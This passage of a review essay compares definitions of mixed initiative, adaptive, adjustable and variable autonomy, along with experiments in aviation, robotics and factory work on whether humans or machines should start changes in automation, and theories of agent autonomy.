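LookOut involves little negotiation. A user could accept its offer, decline it or correct the appointment afterwards. LookOut does not reach Allen's highest level, but it meets Horvitz's definition of mixed initiative as methods that support an efficient, natural interleaving of contributions by users and automated services.

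### Being authorised to seize control

Jiang and Arkin thought definitions of mixed initiative made for conversation and office software left out something robots need. They complained that most roboticists either did not define the term or borrowed a definition from research on human-computer interaction, and cited Kortenkamp's 1997 paper and Bradshaw's 2004 paper on this point. They also found that the borrowed definitions didn't explain what an initiative was.

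"Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction: Definition, Taxonomy, and Survey" defines an initiative as an element of the mission, which can be anything from the robot's low-level motion to the choice of goals. An initiative is mixed only if each member of the team "is authorized to intervene and seize control of it", which requires more than letting each member contribute. Steering is a mixed initiative if the robot may take over when the operator becomes drowsy and the operator may take it back, but not if only the operator may take over.

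Jiang and Arkin divide initiative into goal setting, planning and execution, and count how many of the three are mixed in a system. Of the 16 systems for human-robot teams they examined, eight mixed none, although their developers had called them mixed-initiative. Seven mixed one, usually the control of the robot's motion, and one mixed all three.

Some of the eight failed because the roles were fixed. In a search-and-rescue system by Murphy and colleagues, the robot looked for victims while the operator steered, and neither took over the other's job. This arrangement could still count as Allen's third level, in which an agent leads a subtask assigned in advance. Others failed because they were one-sided. For example, the software that helped plan the Mars Exploration Rovers' activities carried out planning operations only when the user triggered them. LookOut would probably fail too, because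 it contributes to the user's work but never takes control from the user.

Under Jiang and Arkin's own classification, the human and the robot must both have the authority to start taking control, but they don't need an equal chance of keeping it. One system they accept, by Bruemmer and colleagues, lets a robot change modes when the human is driving badly, which it judges mainly from how often the human gives commands and how dangerous those commands are. Bruemmer and colleagues proposed that such a robot could announce that it was taking control and let the human veto the change. In the one system that mixed all three initiatives, by Adams and colleagues, the robot could step in if sensors on the operator's body indicated extreme stress or panic, but the human prevailed in any conflict.

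Jiang and Arkin's condition is a clearer test than Allen's, because it is easier to check whether a robot has the authority to intervene than whether its roles are "negotiated". The two definitions overlap, but neither is simply a stricter version of the other. Two agents that settle every role by discussion, and can never take a job from each other without agreement, would fit Allen's highest level well but seem to fail Jiang and Arkin's condition. A robot that may brake for obstacles while someone else drives can pass that condition without any negotiation.

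### Leading the task and changing the autonomy

The word "initiative" is also ambiguous. In research on dialogue, Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Michael Brown had already distinguished taking the lead in a conversation from taking the lead in developing a plan, which is called task initiative. If a traveller asks how to reach Leeds by noon and the clerk asks which station they are leaving from, the clerk has taken the lead in the conversation. If the clerk then suggests an earlier train with a change at York, the clerk has also taken the lead in the plan.

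Neither is initiative over the level of autonomy, which is the ability to start a change in how much the machine does by itself. Kortenkamp and colleagues' 1997 paper, which brought mixed initiative into research on human-robot teams, shows the difference. They wanted robots to be equal partners, meaning that each side should contribute what it does best, though they conceded that in practice a semi-autonomous system is rarely on an equal footing with the human.

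In their example, a user wants a simulated robot to load a light on a space station. The software works out the steps and, as at the experiment bay, lets the user choose who does each one. The user chooses to do the grasping, and the software tells the user what to grasp. The user closes the wrong arm by mistake and picks up a fire extinguisher. The software continues only once the correct arm has grasped the light. The user then lets the robot take over, and it stows the light in a pouch.

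The software had much of the task initiative here. It chose the steps, prompted the user and held up the work until the user had done the right thing. But only the user could change the robot's level of autonomy. Kortenkamp and colleagues listed as a requirement that the planning software should also be able to change the level, and they intended it to negotiate roles with people, but they had not yet applied it to these tasks. The system they had built combined shared initiative over the task with human initiative over autonomy.

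The reverse can occur with adaptive automation, where a pilot has the initiative over the task while the software has the initiative over autonomy. Calling either arrangement "mixed-initiative" without saying which initiative is mixed omits what a designer most needs to know.

The two kinds of initiative are harder to separate when taking the lead means taking over the work. An operator who takes control of the assembly robots' camera takes the lead in the search and also reduces the robots' autonomy. Similarly, when LookOut fills in an appointment without asking, it takes the lead in scheduling and operates at a higher level of automation than if it had asked. Its users keep a separate form of control because they can change the thresholds that determine whether it asks.

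In *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems* (2001), Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen proposed a way for a program to decide whether to ask its user for information while solving a problem. The program estimates whether the user has the information, is willing to provide it and would understand the question. One of their applications was sports scheduling. Even if a league's organiser could settle a conflict between two matches, the program might carry on alone because the organiser would not understand a question about its internal constraints. Fleming and Cohen also described a qualitative version for applications with too little data to estimate numbers.

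Their 2002 chapter connects the two terms in its title, *Adjusting the Autonomy in Mixed-Initiative Systems by Reasoning about Interaction*. In this account, a mixed-initiative system adjusts its autonomy by choosing when to interact. It gives up some of its autonomy over a decision when it asks for information, and keeps that autonomy when it carries on alone. This works well for a program that solves a problem and sometimes needs information. It fits the space-station robot less well, because the robot's software could ask the user for many things but couldn't change its own level of autonomy.

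### "Mixed initiative" in 2025 and 2026

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 86 papers on software that helps people explore data through charts and other visual displays. It found no consensus among the papers on what makes a system mixed-initiative, and concluded that they had explored only a limited range of the ways people and automation could collaborate.

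For one stage of their review, Monadjemi and colleagues selected 36 papers whose authors called their systems mixed-initiative. This is a sensible way to study how people use the term, but a system could be included even if it didn't let each side take control. They also note that following Horvitz's twelve principles has become one way for an interface to qualify as mixed-initiative. Horvitz offered the principles as advice for good design, so an assistant that shares the lead with its user might fail this test because its timing is bad, and a polite assistant that never takes control might pass.

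Monadjemi and colleagues also describe an approach by Bertini and Lalanne that is closer to Allen's. Bertini and Lalanne call knowledge discovery mixed-initiative when neither the human nor the machine dominates the thinking. As Monadjemi and colleagues point out, this leaves out what each of them does. An analyst and a program might contribute equally to an insight even if the program could only respond to the analyst's clicks.

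The term "mixed initiative" has also moved closer to the vocabulary of adjustable autonomy. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) present a framework for "mixed-initiative interaction under shared autonomy", based on an approach to dividing authority between pilots and aircraft systems. They start by observing that real systems do not operate at a single level of autonomy. When it plans, their software takes into account the terms on which the human and the machine are interacting, instead of relying on a separate set of fixed modes. They write that such systems depend on how, when and under what conditions the human operator intervenes, and for Jiang and Arkin the same questions would apply to the machine.

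## Who should initiate a change: the definitions compared and tested

Any change in a machine's autonomy involves the rights to start the change, decide whether it goes ahead and veto it. The main definitions give these rights to different parties, and most leave at least one unassigned.

| Term | Who may start a change | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation (Vogl and colleagues) | The machine | The machine | Not specified |
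| Adaptive automation with executive logic (Inagaki) | The machine | The operator | The operator, by withholding approval |
| Adaptable automation (Vogl and colleagues) | The operator | The operator | Not specified |
| Adjustable autonomy (Dorais and colleagues) | A user, another system or the machine | Not specified | Not specified |
| Adjustable autonomy (Scerri and colleagues) | The agent | The agent | The user, through constraints written beforehand |
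| Sliding autonomy (Sellner and colleagues) | The robots, or either side, depending on the mode | The robots' software, or an operator who takes over | No formal veto |
| Mixed initiative with negotiated roles (Allen) | Either side | Both, by negotiation | Either side, by refusing |
| Mixed initiative (Jiang and Arkin) | Either side | Whoever seizes control | Not specified |

The last column has the most gaps. Inagaki fills them by rating the decision to reallocate a function on Sheridan's ten-level scale. A machine may take over the navigation only if the pilot approves (level 5), unless the pilot objects in time (level 6), or without asking, and then report it (level 7). The machine starts the change in all three cases, so the term "machine-initiated" doesn't specify how much say the pilot has.

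### One word for opposite arrangements

Later reviews disagree about which term goes with which initiator. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses a classification by Chen and colleagues in which the human changes the autonomy of an adaptable system and the automation changes the autonomy of an adaptive one. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024), which covers 38 papers on robots with an arm on a mobile base, sorts systems in almost the same way but uses different terms.

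| Who may change the autonomy | Hussein and Abbass | Contreras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human | Adaptable | Human-initiative, or adjustable |
| Only the machine | Adaptive | AI-initiative, or sliding |
| Both | Mixed-initiative | Mixed-initiative, or full variable autonomy |

"Adjustable" is the most confusing of these terms. Contreras and colleagues use it when only people make the changes, whereas Scerri and colleagues use it when the agent makes them. In *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021) allow the system, the operator or an external agent to make them. "Sliding" is almost as confusing. Sellner and colleagues observed that only the operator can change control in many sliding-autonomy systems, which Contreras and colleagues would call adjustable.

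Sidaoui and colleagues also give "initiative" their own meaning. In their framework, the robot does all the sensing, planning and acting, and the human never takes over a task completely. They call the initiative "joint" because either side can start an episode of human help, the robot by asking when its measured confidence drops and the supervisor by stepping in after noticing a problem. Jiang and Arkin would not count this as mixed initiative, since neither side seizes a task from the other.

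Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 robotics papers from 2010 to 2021. Thirty of the papers defined the kind of changeable autonomy they discussed, using six different terms: adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy. Most papers on "adaptive autonomy" meant that the robot triggers the change, but papers on "adjustable autonomy" used the term much more loosely. One of these, by Roehr and Shi, treated sliding, adaptive and adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative control as the same thing.

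Reinmund and colleagues propose "variable autonomy" as a name for all these approaches. They define it as a way for people and robots to work together in which the robot becomes more or less autonomous during a task as the context changes. The definition deliberately leaves out who initiates the change. A designer specifies that separately, as human, system or mixed initiative, along with what varies, what triggers the change, and whether changes are planned beforehand or decided during the task.

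"Variable autonomy" is probably the most useful of the umbrella terms, because it doesn't suggest who initiates a change. It is broader than Inagaki's "adaptive" because it includes changes that follow no criterion such as safety or workload, like the late change of runway that forced pilots to land by hand. But its meaning is not settled. Contreras and colleagues include systems in which a human and a robot share a task at a constant level of autonomy, while Reinmund and colleagues say that such sharing is not necessarily variable autonomy.

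Separating out the initiator doesn't remove every ambiguity either. In a system by Bush and colleagues, the robot asks for a change of autonomy when it predicts that it may not reach its goal, and the operator can refuse. Reinmund and colleagues classify this as human initiative because they assign initiative to the party that can put a change into effect, and the robot cannot. Sellner and colleagues assign it to the party that raises the matter, so they used "system initiative" for robots that called for help.

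### Why the machine might start the change

The best-known argument for machine initiation comes from Rouse's 1988 paper on adaptive aiding, which Inagaki quotes. People who most need an aid have the least attention to spare for it. Rouse reasoned that if they had enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid, they could probably do the task with little or no help. An overloaded pilot who has to ask for help must notice the overload, choose a function to hand over and set up the automation while still flying the aircraft.

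The strength of this argument depends on how much work it takes to ask. Unlike pressing one button, programming a flight computer in an emergency is a serious burden. But an easier control doesn't help people who don't know that they need assistance. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied maximum thrust but failed to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash.

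Cali is a favourable case for machine initiation. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so the computer could have inferred the crew's intention from the thrust alone. A machine has much less evidence for inferring whether a pilot is overloaded or a robot's operator is lost.

Human initiation also has a more ordinary drawback. Hussein and Abbass note the criticism that adaptable systems give people the extra job of managing the autonomy. An adaptive system removes that job but gives the automation the authority to delegate. They favour combining the two, for example by letting the automation decide when time is very short and the human decide otherwise.

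### Why people might keep the decision

The opposing view is the principle of human-centred automation, which Inagaki attributes to Charles Billings and David Woods. In its strict form, only the operator may decide how and when to reallocate a function. A machine that requested permission would fit this principle only because the operator could refuse.

Inagaki accepts that the principle is reasonable and gives a practical argument for it. Computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer that might fail can also reassign the work, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their own tasks, which could add to the workload that machine initiation was supposed to reduce.

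Gloria Calhoun's *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) defends human initiation. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta and colleagues (2025) describe her paper as a response to worries about transparency, trust and accountability as systems become more autonomous. Calhoun warned that people may stop accepting automation that changes by itself, or lose track of the situation, particularly if the changes are hard to predict. She also found about ten times as many publications on adaptive as on adaptable automation, so machine initiation may look better supported partly because researchers have studied it more.

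Calhoun wanted researchers to test adaptable automation with efficient interfaces. This is a fair answer to Rouse, since a good interface makes it less work to ask for help. However, Kidwell, Ruff, Parasuraman and Calhoun herself had written in 2012 that adaptable automation can make operators more attentive and confident and less complacent, but can also increase their workload. They concluded that a system that rebalances the workload automatically might be better for overall performance.

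Workers generally benefit from having some control over how they do their jobs, which gives work psychologists another reason to leave changes to people. Berretta and colleagues argue that this matters especially in factory production, where many jobs offer little autonomy and little to think about. On this view, a small increase in mental demands may even be welcome. The argument is a good one for assembly lines, but it hardly applies to a cockpit in an emergency.

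Giving people the right to start a change doesn't guarantee that they stay in control afterwards. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the aircraft down. The autopilot treated this as a disturbance and applied more force to climb, so the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. A human had started the change but had no easy way to reverse it.

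### Inagaki's rejected-takeoff model

Inagaki thought that arguments of this kind could not settle who should have authority, so he built a mathematical model of a single decision, whether to abort a takeoff when an engine fails as the aircraft accelerates down the runway. The pilot must abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and must continue if it has reached V1, because too little runway may be left for stopping. V1 varies between takeoffs with factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

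The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation, or hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is correct. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for instance, can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.
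- A wrong or late decision causes a loss, and its size depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki then compared the expected loss after an alert when the human decides with the expected loss when the computer decides. A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why the better choice changes with speed. Suppose that one alert in five is false and that the computer aborts at every alert. The pilot hesitates in one case out of ten and otherwise chooses correctly. The expected loss is 0.2 times the loss from a needless abort if the computer decides, and 0.1 times the loss from hesitating if the pilot decides.

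| Speed | Loss from a needless abort | Loss from hesitating | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Just below V1 | 5 | 50 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Far below V1, plenty of runway is left, so a moment's hesitation does little harm and the pilot, whose judgement is better, should decide. Just below V1, hesitation could send the plane off the end of the runway, which is a bigger problem than the computer's needless aborts. But if the pilot hesitated in only one case in a hundred, the pilot's expected loss just below V1 would fall to 0.5, and the pilot should keep the decision even there.

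Inagaki's full model leads to a similar conclusion. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore argues that designers should neither fully automate this decision nor always leave it to a human.

He also proved that pilots could keep authority at all times only if the display changed. The phrase "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so pilots have to interpret it and sometimes get it wrong. A display could read "Abort" or "Go" instead. However, when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in experiments in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the pilot and computer traded authority.

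The model is the clearest argument against giving either side permanent authority, because it doesn't assume the machine is reliable. Even a computer with a fallible sensor can be the better decision-maker for a second or two. But the conclusion depends on estimates of how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate, which are hard to get for rare emergencies. The computer also needs the right V1. If someone entered the wrong aircraft weight, the computer might take over at the wrong speed or abort too late to stop.

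The best arrangement can also depend on the measure. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated an emergency at a nuclear power plant, in which operators have to shut off the coolant flow in a pipe. They compared automation that needed approval (level 5), automation that operators could veto (level 6) and automation that acted and then reported (level 7). Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, while level 7, which gave operators the least say, put the least mental load on them.

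### Experiments with several tasks at once

In the early laboratory experiments, people typically had to manage resources, monitor a system and keep a moving target centred at the same time. Inagaki summarises several of these experiments but does not give their sample sizes.

Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared three conditions: participants did everything by hand, had the target-tracking task automated, or chose when to automate it. They managed resources more efficiently when they could choose. This shows that letting people choose can be better than a fixed arrangement. It has little bearing on whether people choose better than a machine would, though it is often cited in favour of human initiation.

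Hilburn and colleagues (1993) compared executive logic with emergency logic and found that people performed slightly worse when the computer invoked the automation. The computer detects the event under both, so the experiment is better evidence about approval than about initiation. It suggests that people do a little better if the computer waits for their approval.

Two experiments by Harris and colleagues support Rouse more directly. In 1994 they compared human-initiated with computer-initiated automation and found that human initiation might be less beneficial when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In 1993 they had found that tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it. Fatigue is one of the main reasons to offer help, so a system that waits for people to ask may fail those who are tired.

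Who should initiate a change seems to depend partly on stress. Sauer and colleagues (2012) compared adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress. Johnson reports that people under high stress managed the system more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the changes themselves. Automation that activated when performance fell sometimes left people more tired and anxious, with a higher perceived workload, than automation triggered by events or by the operator. Under low stress, no arrangement had a clear advantage in performance on the main task.

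The finding about anxiety is plausible, because people may feel reprimanded when a machine takes over after a mistake. The event-triggered and performance-triggered versions in this experiment both started changes by themselves, but people reacted to them differently, so "machine-initiated" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

Kidwell and colleagues' 2012 experiment used a simulation of unmanned aircraft in which each participant worked with both system-initiated and operator-initiated changes. Reinmund and colleagues point out that the experimenters used performance on secondary tasks as a proxy for how well participants understood the situation. The proxy is reasonable, but an operator might do well on a secondary task because they have stopped paying much attention to the main one.

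### Robots that could take over from their drivers

Manolis Chiou's group at the University of Birmingham ran some of the most direct comparisons. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) let people switch a robot between remote control and autonomous driving by pressing a button. In some conditions, software could also make the switch. It compared the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed an ideal planner would achieve, and switched modes if the robot fell far enough behind. It did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver might have been getting out of a difficult position.

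A simpler version with a fixed threshold had switched too often in a pilot test to be practical. To decide how large a shortfall should count, the researchers used records of when people had chosen to switch in an earlier experiment, so the software partly imitated human judgement about when to change control.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. At some points, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors. At others, the drivers had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot around part of a university building in a mock search for disaster victims, with stuffed toys representing the living and the dead.

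| Average result | Only the operator could switch | Either could switch | Only the software could switch | Remote control only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot: time in seconds | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 | – |
| Simulated robot: workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Simulated robot: number of switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Real robot: time in seconds | 327.9 | 349.5 | – | 366.3 |
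| Real robot: workload score | 25.9 | 29.9 | – | 38.9 |
| Real robot: number of switches | 9.1 | 15.1 | – | – |

In the simulation, people were slowest and reported the highest workload when only they could switch. This appears to favor letting the software start changes, but the results for that condition came from the earlier experiment, which the same people had completed seven months before they used the new software. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that the extra practice may have affected the comparison.

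The software's own switches can explain only part of the improvement, which is another reason for caution. When either side could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and it made none for four of the 16 participants. Participants may also have worked better because they knew the software would step in. One said that even if they completely neglected the robot, it would at least do something meaningful.

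The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Drivers who had sole control of switching were significantly faster than drivers who had only remote control. When the software could switch too, the average time was between the other two averages and did not differ significantly from either. Workload was about the same whether or not the software could switch.

Chiou and colleagues think the main reason was that people and software were competing for control. Some drivers moved closer to a hazard sign to read it or to get better light. The software treated this as poor progress toward the goal and switched to autonomous driving, so the driver switched back. Drivers generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive. The more often it intervened, the longer people took to finish, although this could be because it intervened more for drivers who were already struggling.

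Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of who could switch in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*. Twenty people each completed five runs of the same simulated rescue, ten with a robot that only the operator could switch and ten with one that the software could switch too. The two groups did equally well at navigation. People were still improving after five runs and about an hour and a quarter, so practice may well have contributed to the difference in the earlier simulation. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either arrangement.

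Some systems need both the robot and the person to be able to initiate a change, because each notices different problems. Sidaoui and colleagues built a system that solves jigsaw puzzles and can ask a person for help when it is unsure. The system did better when the person could also step in unasked than when the person helped only on request. Sellner and colleagues likewise advise letting operators intervene if robots miss most of their own errors.

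### A gearbox assembled by hand and robot

Berretta and colleagues moved the comparison from driving to factory work. Their 27 participants each assembled a simple gearbox four times with the help of a robot arm. For ten people, the arm ran at a constant 65% of its maximum speed. Eleven could choose among 30%, 65% and 100% with buttons. For the remaining six, a camera tracked the person's head and hands, and the arm slowed automatically as they came nearer, from full speed beyond 75 centimetres to a stop at 25.

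| Average result | Constant speed | Person changes the speed | Robot changes the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time per gearbox, in seconds | 446 | 381 | 320 |
| Absorption in the work ("flow") | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Perceived demands of the task | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

People whose robot adjusted its own speed felt significantly more absorbed in their work than people whose robot ran at a constant speed, and thought the workplace suited them better. People who could set the speed themselves reported significantly more autonomy than the constant-speed group, but also higher demands. The significant differences in absorption and demands were between one of the variable-speed groups and the constant-speed group, so they don't establish whether it is better for the robot or the person to initiate a change.

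The working times differ significantly between all three groups, partly because the constant-speed robot could not exceed 65% speed, while the others could reach 100%. Berretta and colleagues acknowledge that a faster constant speed could have changed the result. People with the buttons changed the speed only about once on average, and most soon set it to the maximum, so for much of the experiment they were in effect working with a faster constant-speed robot.

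The automatic condition is not a pure case of machine initiation either, because anyone who worked out that the arm slowed when they leaned in could control its speed by moving. Berretta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people in this condition also reported fairly high autonomy. The robot started each change, but in response to a movement the person could choose to make, which is much easier to accept than a change based on a hidden estimate of workload.

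### Why a comfortable operator may not be a safe one

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies is the broadest evidence available. In it, changeable automation reduced workload (Hedges' g = 0.50), increased trust (0.40), and improved task performance (0.35) and safety-related measures (0.30). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and all four improvements are small to moderate.

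These figures support letting autonomy vary, but they don't show who should initiate a change, because Johnson counted both system-initiated and user-initiated switching as "adaptive" and compared the combined group with manual or fixed automation. Johnson recorded who had the authority in each study but gives no separate pooled figure for each kind. Johnson recommends that both the system and the user be able to start changes, and that people be able to override the machine quickly. This recommendation fits the experiments but does not follow from the pooled numbers.

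The safety figure calls for particular caution because few of the studies could measure accidents. Johnson relied instead on substitutes such as how well people understood the situation and how they responded when automation failed. There was even less evidence on whether people kept their skills, since only two studies had them do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

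Most direct comparisons of initiators focused on workload, speed, confidence or comfort, and these can improve without an improvement in safety. In the gearbox experiment, the only robot that slowed down and stopped as people came close got the lowest ratings for safety and comfort, though the differences were not significant. People who controlled the speed with buttons felt about as safe as those with the constant-speed robot, even after most of them had set it to the maximum. Feeling in control seems to have mattered more to them than the arm's speed near their hands.

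Chiou's experiments have a related gap. Reported workload was lowest when only the software could switch and the driver had to accept its choice, but the researchers tested that condition only in simulation. With the real robot, the software sometimes misread what people were doing, but drivers could always take back control. The experiments therefore did not measure what happens when the software is wrong and the driver cannot overrule it.

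The participants and settings limit the evidence too. Of the 28 experiments with human participants that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 11 relied on university students and five on members of the research team. Half of the experiments took place in simulations. Researchers also variously interpreted frequent switching as a sign of trust, reliance on the automation or efficient interaction. They studied the operator and usually left out passengers and bystanders, who are most at risk from a bad change of control and have no say in it.

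Inagaki gives an example in which low workload is part of the danger. A driver is using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead when another car cuts in between them. The driver assumes the system has detected the new car and will slow down, but it is still following the original one. The driver does not brake because he or she is relaxed, has little to do and trusts the system. A questionnaire filled in just before the collision would have given a very good result despite the danger.

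## Whether autonomy belongs to the agent or to a relationship

People who adjust a machine's autonomy need some idea of what they are adjusting. If autonomy is a relationship rather than a property of the machine, it may change when a different person takes the controls, even though the machine itself has not changed.

### Autonomy as the making of one's own goals

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, laid the foundations of the most developed agent-centred view. In a later version, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003), they sort things by what those things have:

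| Kind of thing | What it must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Capabilities | A knife in a drawer |
| Agent | Capabilities and goals | The same knife while someone cuts a steak with it |
| Autonomous agent | Capabilities, goals and motivations | A riveting robot with motivations such as hunger and achievement |

A goal specifies a state of affairs to bring about. A motivation is a standing desire or preference that gives rise to goals. Greed, for example, may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Each motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can vary. If an agent's hunger grows past a threshold, the agent searches its known goals for the one that would best satisfy its motivations.

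The main argument for this definition is that goals must originate somewhere. The knife has a goal only because the diner gives it one. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must produce their own. Luck and colleagues call only those agents "autonomous".

They also argue that needing help doesn't make an agent less autonomous. If Michael cannot finish a paper alone, he has to persuade Steve to help, and Steve may refuse. Unlike the knife, a person who defers to an expert has chosen to defer and can stop. This is a good reason not to equate autonomy with independence, since almost nobody is independent in the ordinary sense.

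On this definition, an agent either generates its own goals or does not, so autonomy has no degrees. It also means that nobody can control an agent's autonomy from outside. Designers can only give the agent motivations that will steer it the way they want. Luck and colleagues don't recommend building such agents everywhere, and they warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control. They accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy because engineers can measure independence by degrees.

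The definition is weakest where it separates a motivation from ordinary programming. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a variable that rises as its battery drains and sends it back to the charger. The vacuum cleaner is an autonomous agent if that variable counts as hunger, and if it doesn't, the definition needs a further test. *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, a short paper by Luck and d'Inverno, cites Luc Steels's view that most robots are merely automatic because they are not independent of their designers' control. But designers would choose an artificial agent's motivations too. Luck and d'Inverno could fairly answer that people don't choose their hunger either, but that makes "generated within" a less demanding condition than it first appears.

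### Autonomous from whom, and for what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, claimed that autonomy is relational. He distinguished two kinds: autonomy from the environment, which an agent has if stimuli don't simply trigger its behaviour, and social autonomy, which it has in relation to other agents. He also distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. Luck and colleagues cite his notion of goal autonomy in support of their own definition, but the two sides differ over whether goal autonomy is the whole of autonomy or one part of it.

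Castelfranchi based social autonomy on dependence. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, state the definition this way:

*If agent A lacks some means of performing task t (an ability, knowledge or an external resource) and depends on agent B to provide it, then A is not autonomous from B with respect to t.*

A delivery robot that cannot open doors depends on the receptionist when it delivers inside an office building, but not when it leaves parcels at the gate. If someone wedges the door open, the robot becomes autonomous from the receptionist for indoor deliveries too. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add that joining a group limits an agent's autonomy but may increase it by giving the agent new powers and resources. If the building's managers give the robot an electronic key, it has to follow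 their rules but no longer needs the receptionist.

Depending on someone is different from taking their orders. The robot may depend on the receptionist to hold the door without the receptionist telling it where to go. Carabelea and colleagues, whom Nowostawski and Purvis (2007) quote in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, define autonomy in terms of orders. In their definition, an agent X is autonomous with respect to Y for some matter p, in context C, if Y does not impose X's behaviour regarding p in that context.

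Nowostawski and Purvis thought "impose" was too vague and replaced it with a condition on the agent's inputs:

- B controls A in a given context if B can write to every data source that A uses there.
- A is relatively autonomous if no single agent can do this.
- A is absolutely autonomous if no set of agents, even acting together, can do it.

A travel agent program that reads its user's instructions, an airline's price list and a public weather forecast is relatively autonomous, because neither the user nor the airline writes all three. It is absolutely autonomous only if at least one of its sources does not depend on any agent's output. In a closed system, where every source depends on some agent in the system, no agent can be absolutely autonomous. Nowostawski and Purvis argue that agents need outside influence to keep learning, so absolute autonomy would be a poor aim even if engineers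 could achieve it.

This definition is precise, but it measures access to inputs rather than influence over behaviour. If the travel program stops whenever its user types "stop", the user has a decisive kind of control. The program would still count as autonomous from the user, because the user does not write to the price list or the forecast.

Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor set out to quantify relative autonomy in a 2001 paper. Luck and colleagues describe the paper as distinguishing three kinds: autonomy from the user; autonomy from the environment, which changes with how predictable the environment is; and group autonomy, an agent's freedom from interference by other agents. One agent can therefore have several values at once. For example, a warehouse robot may rarely hear from its user but constantly have to give way to other robots. Separate values are more informative than a single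 number, but someone still has to decide which of them should change, and when.

Later reviews mostly combine the two views. *Autonomy Reconsidered* finds that many definitions pair what a robot can do with its relationship to a human partner. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) also include the observer, arguing that because machines are deterministic, the difference between automation and autonomy depends on how a human perceives the machine. A pilot who readily trusts an autopilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. This is good evidence about how people experience machines, but defining autonomy by perception would make a drone's autonomy depend partly on how well its pilot understands the software.

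### What a client hands over

If autonomy is relational, people adjust it by changing what they delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi built their account of adjustable autonomy on this idea. In their account, a client delegates a task to a contractor. They define a task as a pair, (action, goal), because delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a result also delegates at least one action that produces it.

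In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely, as in "book seat 41 on the 7:00 train to Geneva on Tuesday", and the contractor only has to carry it out. In open delegation, the client specifies less, or only the result, as in "get me to Geneva by eleven on Tuesday". The contractor then has to make a plan and perhaps choose among several. A client can also leave the timing or the condition open. If a manager tells an assistant to book a hotel "if it's needed", the assistant has to work out what would make it necessary.

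Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is often unavoidable. The client may not know enough about local conditions to specify every step, and even a contractor with very detailed instructions has to monitor and adapt its own movements. When a client delegates only part of a plan and leaves that part open, the two may carry out a plan that neither fully knows.

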